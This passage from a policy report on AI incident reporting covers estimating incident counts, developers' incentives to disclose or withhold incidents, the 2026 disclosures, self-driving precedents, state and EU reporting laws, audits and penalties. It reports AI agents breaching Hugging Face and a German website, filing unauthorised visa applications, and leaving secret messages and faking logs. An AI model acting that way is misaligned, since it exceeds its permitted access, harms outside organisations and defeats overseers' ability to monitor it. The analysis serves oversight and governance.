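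The main assumption is that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists that follow the same news violate this assumption. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, but only 150 reach the news. If the lists independently pick up 60 and 50 of those 150, about 20 will appear on both, and the estimate will again be 150. That is the number of incidents in the news, so the estimate misses the other 850.

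The public lists are not independent. They probably draw on many of the same articles, and by May 2024 AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. Even among incidents in the news, the most prominent are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Missed matches have the opposite effect. If a researcher misses 5 of the 20 matches because the lists describe the same events differently, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. The OECD monitor tends to split one event into several entries, which makes missed matches more likely.

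A better second list would come from a different source, such as insurance claims, hospital records or the transcripts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected. A harm that nobody recognises as an AI failure would still be missing from all of them.

### Whether benchmarks and incidents agree

If safety benchmarks measure what they are meant to, models with better scores should cause less harm per unit of use. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They assigned each incident one main cause.

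| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but can't by itself anticipate the harms to children that people report most often. In one case, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The model's error was ordinary, but it led to serious harm because the procedure let police respond without a person first checking the alarm.

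The study reports only counts of incidents by type, so it doesn't test whether models with better benchmark scores cause fewer incidents. The 15% probably understates the share of incidents that model tests could cover, because the researchers chose the cause closest to the harm. When somebody used an image generator to make sexual pictures of classmates, for example, they recorded misuse, even though a test of whether the generator refuses such requests would have been relevant. Misuse and model failures together account for 37% of the incidents.

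The classification is also uncertain. Two people independently coded a sample of 150 incidents, and their agreement on causes was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Jiao and colleagues consider enough only for provisional conclusions. The data also include only incidents that someone reported. Cases of sexualised images are common, while a child's gradually increasing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone can report.

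The chatbot estimates by Mengesha and colleagues can't settle the question either, because the researchers calculated the number of bad responses from OpenAI's test results. The estimated number of bad responses per conversation therefore had to fall as those results improved.

Good safety scores are also compatible with rising incident counts. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" for ordinary use on the AILuminate safety benchmark, although all the models tested did worse against jailbreaks. If a model's harm rate halves while its use triples, a benchmark can correctly show an improvement even though total harm rises by 50%.

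Comparing safety benchmark scores directly with harm would require each model's score, its recorded incidents, how much it is used and some estimate of the share of its incidents that get reported. It would also require more developers than the field has. If a researcher had perfect data for nine developers and found a correlation of 0.5 between safety scores and low harm rates, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.87, which is compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

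Individual incidents can still show what a benchmark leaves out. One case in the study is that of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Jiao and colleagues argue that such conversations can end in harm even when no single reply breaks a safety rule, so a test that scores replies one at a time would miss the danger. An evaluator can test whole conversations without first knowing how common such cases are.

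## Why developers report or withhold incidents

A developer is often the first to know that its AI system has caused an incident, and must then decide whether to disclose it. That decision is one of the reporting filters that determine whether a harm is counted publicly, and the developer's interests affect it more than most of the others.

### The disclosure decision

Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a developer c in bad publicity, lost customers and official inquiries. If it stays silent, there is a probability p that outsiders will discover the incident anyway. The developer then bears a larger cost, K, because people also learn that it concealed the incident. A developer that considers only its own costs will disclose when

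c < p × K

Suppose a developer would lose 10 units by disclosing an incident (c) and 40 if it withheld the incident and outsiders discovered it (K). The developer discloses only if the chance of outside discovery is above 25%. If a confidential reporting channel cuts the loss from disclosing to 4, that threshold falls to 10%.

The chance of discovery varies a lot between incidents. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, that company may notice, but if it misbehaves inside its developer's own test environment, probably nobody outside will. Suppose developers A and B each have ten incidents. Eight of A's and two of B's affect other companies and have a 50% chance of discovery, while the rest have a 5% chance. If a developer loses 10 units by disclosing an incident and 40 if a withheld incident is discovered, A minimizes its expected loss by disclosing eight incidents and B by disclosing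 two.

This rule covers only incidents the developer knows about. A developer that never searches its records may face less blame if an incident comes out, because it didn't conceal anything. If it would then lose 20 instead of 40, and the chance of discovery is 30%, its expected loss from not searching is 6. Finding and disclosing the incident would mean a loss of 10. The developer will therefore search only if what it learns is worth more than 4 to it, for example because it can fix the fault before something worse happens.

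Company filings offer some evidence that companies are more likely to disclose risks that could cost them money. US securities law requires listed companies to describe the risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The filings described the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. System failures tend to cost the company money, while harms spread across the public rarely give anyone a legal claim.

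The companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. The study looked only at securities filings, so a company may have disclosed an incident elsewhere. The study measured disclosures but not the costs behind them, and it left out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What other developers change

One developer's disclosure can make disclosure less harmful for the next. The first developer to admit that its agents broke into another company's systems gets most of the attention, and those that follow can present their own cases as part of an industry-wide problem. Suppose three developers have each had one such incident, with chances of discovery of 30%, 20% and 12%. Being found out would do a developer 40 units of harm, while disclosing would at first do 10. The expected harm from staying silent is therefore 12, 8 and 4.8 units, so only the first developer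 discloses. If this lowers the harm from disclosing to 4 units for the other two, they disclose as well. The public count goes from zero to three within weeks, although the incidents may have happened months apart. If the first developer's chance of discovery had been 24%, its expected harm from staying silent would have been 9.6 units, and the count would have stayed at zero.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies began to describe AI risks in their securities filings at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, rather than following the first companies to do so. This is weak evidence about incident reporting, because warning investors about a possible risk is much less embarrassing than admitting an incident.

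Developers also share a reputation. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models groups in which outsiders see only part of each member's record and judge members partly by the group's past behaviour. A member of a distrusted group gains less from behaving well because outsiders remain suspicious, so distrust can persist after the members who caused it have left.

Suppose an incident at one of five AI developers causes a scandal that costs the five 50 in total. If customers know which developer was responsible, that developer loses all 50. If customers can't tell the developers apart, each loses 10. The responsible developer then has only a fifth as much incentive to prevent the incident, and the other four have a reason to discourage it from disclosing what happened.

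Rivals can also benefit from a disclosure. If a developer explains why its safeguards failed, others can fix the same weakness before it causes an incident. Suppose the lesson is worth 6 to each of four rivals and the developer loses 10 by disclosing it. The industry gains 14 overall, but the developer is worse off by 10 because it already knew the lesson. Each developer would therefore like the others to disclose their failures.

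Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Under the unravelling argument, readers will instead punish silence, but they can only do so if they know there was something to report.

### The disclosures of 2026

In July 2026, the hosting site Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. Anthropic's announcement concerned three outside organisations, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests involved dated back to April.

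In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a Mission Local article. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself told the government about the applications and that the government processed none of them.

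| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents and a German website | May | Early September | Reuters |
| Anthropic's model and the visa applications | May and August | October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 and 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

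A monthly count of these incidents by publication date would have shown none in May or June and a sudden increase in July. By the end of October, it was clear that agents had hijacked the German website and filed some of the visa applications in May, so this count would have placed the start of the problem at least two months too late. Counting incidents by the date they happened would have meant revising the totals for months.

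The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and, according to KQED, more than 17,000 automated actions. The visa applications could count as one faulty test, two episodes or 20 wrongful filings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem as unsolved because there is no common rule for deciding whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

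The timing fits the disclosure rule, but it doesn't show why any company disclosed what it knew. Hugging Face had already described the attack when OpenAI published, so outsiders were more likely to find out who was behind it. But according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, which means it published one day after finding out. A company that didn't want to conceal anything might also have published that quickly.

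Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that, after OpenAI's announcement, AI companies quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic and Meta may have disclosed theirs because OpenAI's disclosure made doing so less damaging, or because they had only just found them. Either way, developers that searched their records now know of more incidents than they otherwise would. A developer with no known incidents may have had none, or may never have looked.

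Outside investigators could answer only some of these questions. OpenAI gave the research organisations METR and Redwood Research access covering only June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their findings therefore can't establish what OpenAI knew about the German incident or when.

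### Self-driving cars

The closest precedent comes from self-driving cars, whose developers have reported failures under common rules for years. California requires companies that test these cars with a safety driver to report every disengagement, which is when the technology fails and the car leaves autonomous mode, or when the driver has to take over for safety. Companies have to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and their judgments have differed widely.

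Apple's report for 2018 listed almost 70,000 disengagements in about 80,000 miles, or roughly one every 1.1 miles. Its drivers took over whenever the car met a situation that might be too difficult for it. Midway through the year, Apple began to count only what it called important disengagements, and reported one about every 2,000 miles. Waymo reported one disengagement about every 11,000 miles that year. Waymo's cars therefore went about 10,000 times as far between disengagements as Apple's by Apple's first count, and about 5.5 times as far by its second.

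Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for several years, arguing that its driver-assistance features needed constant supervision and so fell outside the state's reporting rule. Companies can lower their disengagement rates by testing on easy roads or by telling drivers to intervene less, which would make the tests more dangerous. In January 2020, Cruise's chief technology officer, Kyle Vogt, publicly rejected the idea that disengagements show whether a self-driving car is ready for commercial use.

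Crashes are harder to exclude by narrowing a definition, but companies differ in how many they learn about. In 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars and advanced driver-assistance systems. In the agency's first summary of driver-assistance crashes, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392. The agency warned against using these numbers to compare companies, partly because it had not adjusted them for distance driven. Some companies' cars also transmit crash data automatically, while other companies rely on customer complaints, so a company that detects more of its crashes can look less safe.

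A company can report an incident but leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did after a crash in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, omitted the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. It later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. A law firm that Cruise had hired concluded that staff had tried to show the full video in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered and staff had failed to mention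 the dragging.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, so most of K in the disclosure rule came from a regulator's power to stop the company from operating. California's and New York's AI laws don't require developers to hold a permit, so those states have no similar sanction for a developer that conceals an incident.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets more detailed deadlines.

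| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, with California's definition | Serious incident, meaning death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | Without undue delay under the Act, and 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
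| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports | No duty to publish reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

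Both states also require notice to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, this notice doesn't replace the 72-hour report (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. The second condition prevents a developer from postponing its report indefinitely by never finishing its investigation.

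The main difference between the state laws and the EU's is the trigger. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents in California and New York:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, defined by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, results in harm;
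- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last definition doesn't require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena asked whether the attack on Hugging Face met it. The test was not designed to elicit this behaviour, but it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and it was harder still to show that catastrophic risk was materially higher. A California official told lawmakers on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

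Later that month, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This was evidence of deception, though not necessarily of a catastrophic risk, and it came from an investigation that OpenAI had voluntarily allowed. A law that requires developers to report only once such evidence exists will often miss the incidents that most need investigating. Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report information that is likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks.

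Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same attack was reportable under EU law. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, so an EU count would include an incident that California's leaves out. Herbosch warns that similar incidents in future may not be reportable even in the EU.

None of these laws has yet produced a public count of incidents. California's first summary is due in 2027 and will combine the developers' reports without naming them. If it lists no incidents, readers won't know whether none met the definition or whether developers broke the law by not reporting them. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to disclose while the government checks their claims, and argues that California must still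 make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

Reports may also move from one authority to another. According to SB 53 on Counsel Stack, California may accept a federal reporting rule as equivalent even if that rule doesn't require reports to the state. California's total could then fall because developers were reporting to the federal government instead. Hoefer reports that a White House task force is designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. In the EU, reports about models and about high-risk systems go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine them.

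### Common definitions and near misses

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A reporting duty with the same wording would cover the attack, but it might not cover the visa applications, since the State Department said its systems had never been compromised.

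If every developer had to report incidents, candid developers would be at less of a disadvantage. Counts would also be easier to compare, provided that developers interpreted the definition in the same way. The disengagement reports show that a shared rule doesn't ensure this. A regulator could publish worked examples, such as whether 20 visa applications count as one incident, and ask every developer to classify the same test cases. If two developers classified them very differently, readers would know not to compare their totals.

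GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Having more reports would make real changes easier to distinguish from chance. But the construction data showed that an injury rate made up mostly of minor injuries can be unrelated to deaths, so a regulator should count near misses separately from serious harm. It should also keep publishing a total under the old definition for a year or two, so that readers don't mistake the increase from the wider definition for a surge in incidents.

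Outsiders are unlikely to discover a near miss. If the chance of discovery is 5% and a developer would lose 40 if caught concealing the incident, its expected loss from staying silent is 2. It will report voluntarily only if it expects to lose less than that by reporting.

### Protected reporting

Aviation has made reporting less risky through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems in confidence, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. Pilots don't have to trust the FAA with their names because they report to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence.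 This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists to find hazards, warns users not to treat its counts as rates. Reports are voluntary, so a count shows only that at least that many people reported a problem, and a change in the count may reflect a change in people's willingness to report. A count of protected AI reports would be just as unsuitable for ranking developers, even if the reports themselves were very useful.

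AI incident reports would also be harder to keep anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly for dozens of airlines, but only a few developers train the most capable models. Anyone who follows AI news would recognise a report about hundreds of agents attacking a site that hosts models, even if it didn't name OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine their reports as well as anonymise them. This would hide individual cases better, but developers would also share more of their reputation, because readers couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones.

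Employees could also use a protected channel to report incidents. Their interests differ from their employer's, and if they can report safely, the employer will have to assume that an incident is more likely to come out. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 already requires whistleblower protections.

### Independent detection and audits for missing reports

A developer has less to gain from silence when others can detect its incidents. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but the public learned whose agents were responsible only when OpenAI disclosed it. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace agents and rules about which data developers must keep. Automated monitoring alone is not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

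An audit for missing reports starts from the developer's raw logs instead of its list of incidents. Suppose an auditor examines a random sample of the logs and finds ten reportable incidents, six of which the developer had reported. The developer then reported an estimated 60% of its incidents. If it reported 12 in total, the best estimate of the true number is 12/0.6, or 20. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the reported share runs from 26% to 88%. The true number could therefore be anywhere from 16 (the 12 reported plus the 4 unreported ones the auditor found) to about 46.

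An observer could use such estimates to correct a comparison between developers. In the earlier example, the two developers had 60 and 40 recorded harms. If audits found that these were 60% and 20% of their actual harms, dividing by those shares would give the true totals of 100 and 200.

An audit can also lead a developer to disclose an incident. If a developer would lose 10 by disclosing and 40 by being caught concealing the incident, disclosure is the better choice only when the chance of discovery exceeds 25%. The developer therefore stays silent if outsiders have only a 10% chance of discovering it. If an auditor also examines a random fifth of the logs and would recognise the incident there, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, and the developer discloses.

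For this to work, the auditor needs complete logs and the freedom to choose the sample. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation would not have been enough, because they excluded the weeks before June 26. Auditors should also test detection, for example by staging harmless incidents and counting how many the developer notices. Otherwise a developer with poor monitoring could pass an audit that checks only whether it reported the incidents it knew about. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident and will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. How useful these audits are for incident counts will depend on whether auditors look for missing reports or only check that a developer has a reporting procedure.

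### Penalties that deter harm and penalties that suppress reports

Supporters of penalties argue that penalizing incidents will lead developers to prevent more of them. Opponents reply that developers will hide incidents instead. Under the disclosure rule, the effect on reporting depends on whether the penalty is for the incident or for concealing it.

| Penalty | Cost of disclosing | Cost of discovered concealment | Chance of discovery needed for disclosure |
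|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 20 for the incident | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| 20 for concealing it | 10 | 60 | 17% |

Suppose the chance of discovery is 30%. Without a penalty for the incident, the developer discloses it at a cost of 10. With a penalty of 20, disclosure costs 30, while silence has an expected cost of 18 (a 30% chance of a cost of 60). The developer now stays silent, but it also has more reason to prevent incidents, because the expected cost of each one has risen from 10 to 18.

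Both sides can therefore be right, and the public count becomes misleading. Suppose the penalty reduces the number of incidents from 100 to 75, but the share made public falls from 100% to 30%. The public count would drop from 100 to about 23, a fall of about 77%, when the number of incidents fell by only 25%.

Evidence from mining supports the case for deterrence. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found US mines had fewer injuries after the law required operators to include safety records in their financial reports. However, operators report these injuries themselves, so part of the drop could come from less complete reporting.

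The California and New York laws allow fines for failing to report incidents, which encourages disclosure, but the fines are small. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine is at most $100,000. The EU's maximum fine for the same developer would be $600 million.

A lower penalty for developers that report their own incidents can preserve most of the deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the general argument in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In the example, if the penalty were 7 instead of 20 for a developer that reports itself, disclosure would cost 17, slightly less than the expected cost of 18 from staying silent. The developer would report the incident and still have almost as strong a reason to prevent the next one. GovAI proposes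 to pilot a similar arrangement, a safe harbour for early and candid reports.

Reducing the penalty for developers who disclose an incident encourages reporting only if concealment is risky enough. If discovery would cost a developer 60 and has a 10% chance of happening, concealment has an expected cost of 6. Disclosure costs 10 even if the regulator waives the whole penalty. Audits or outside detection would have to raise the chance of discovery above about 17% before a full waiver made disclosure less costly than concealment.
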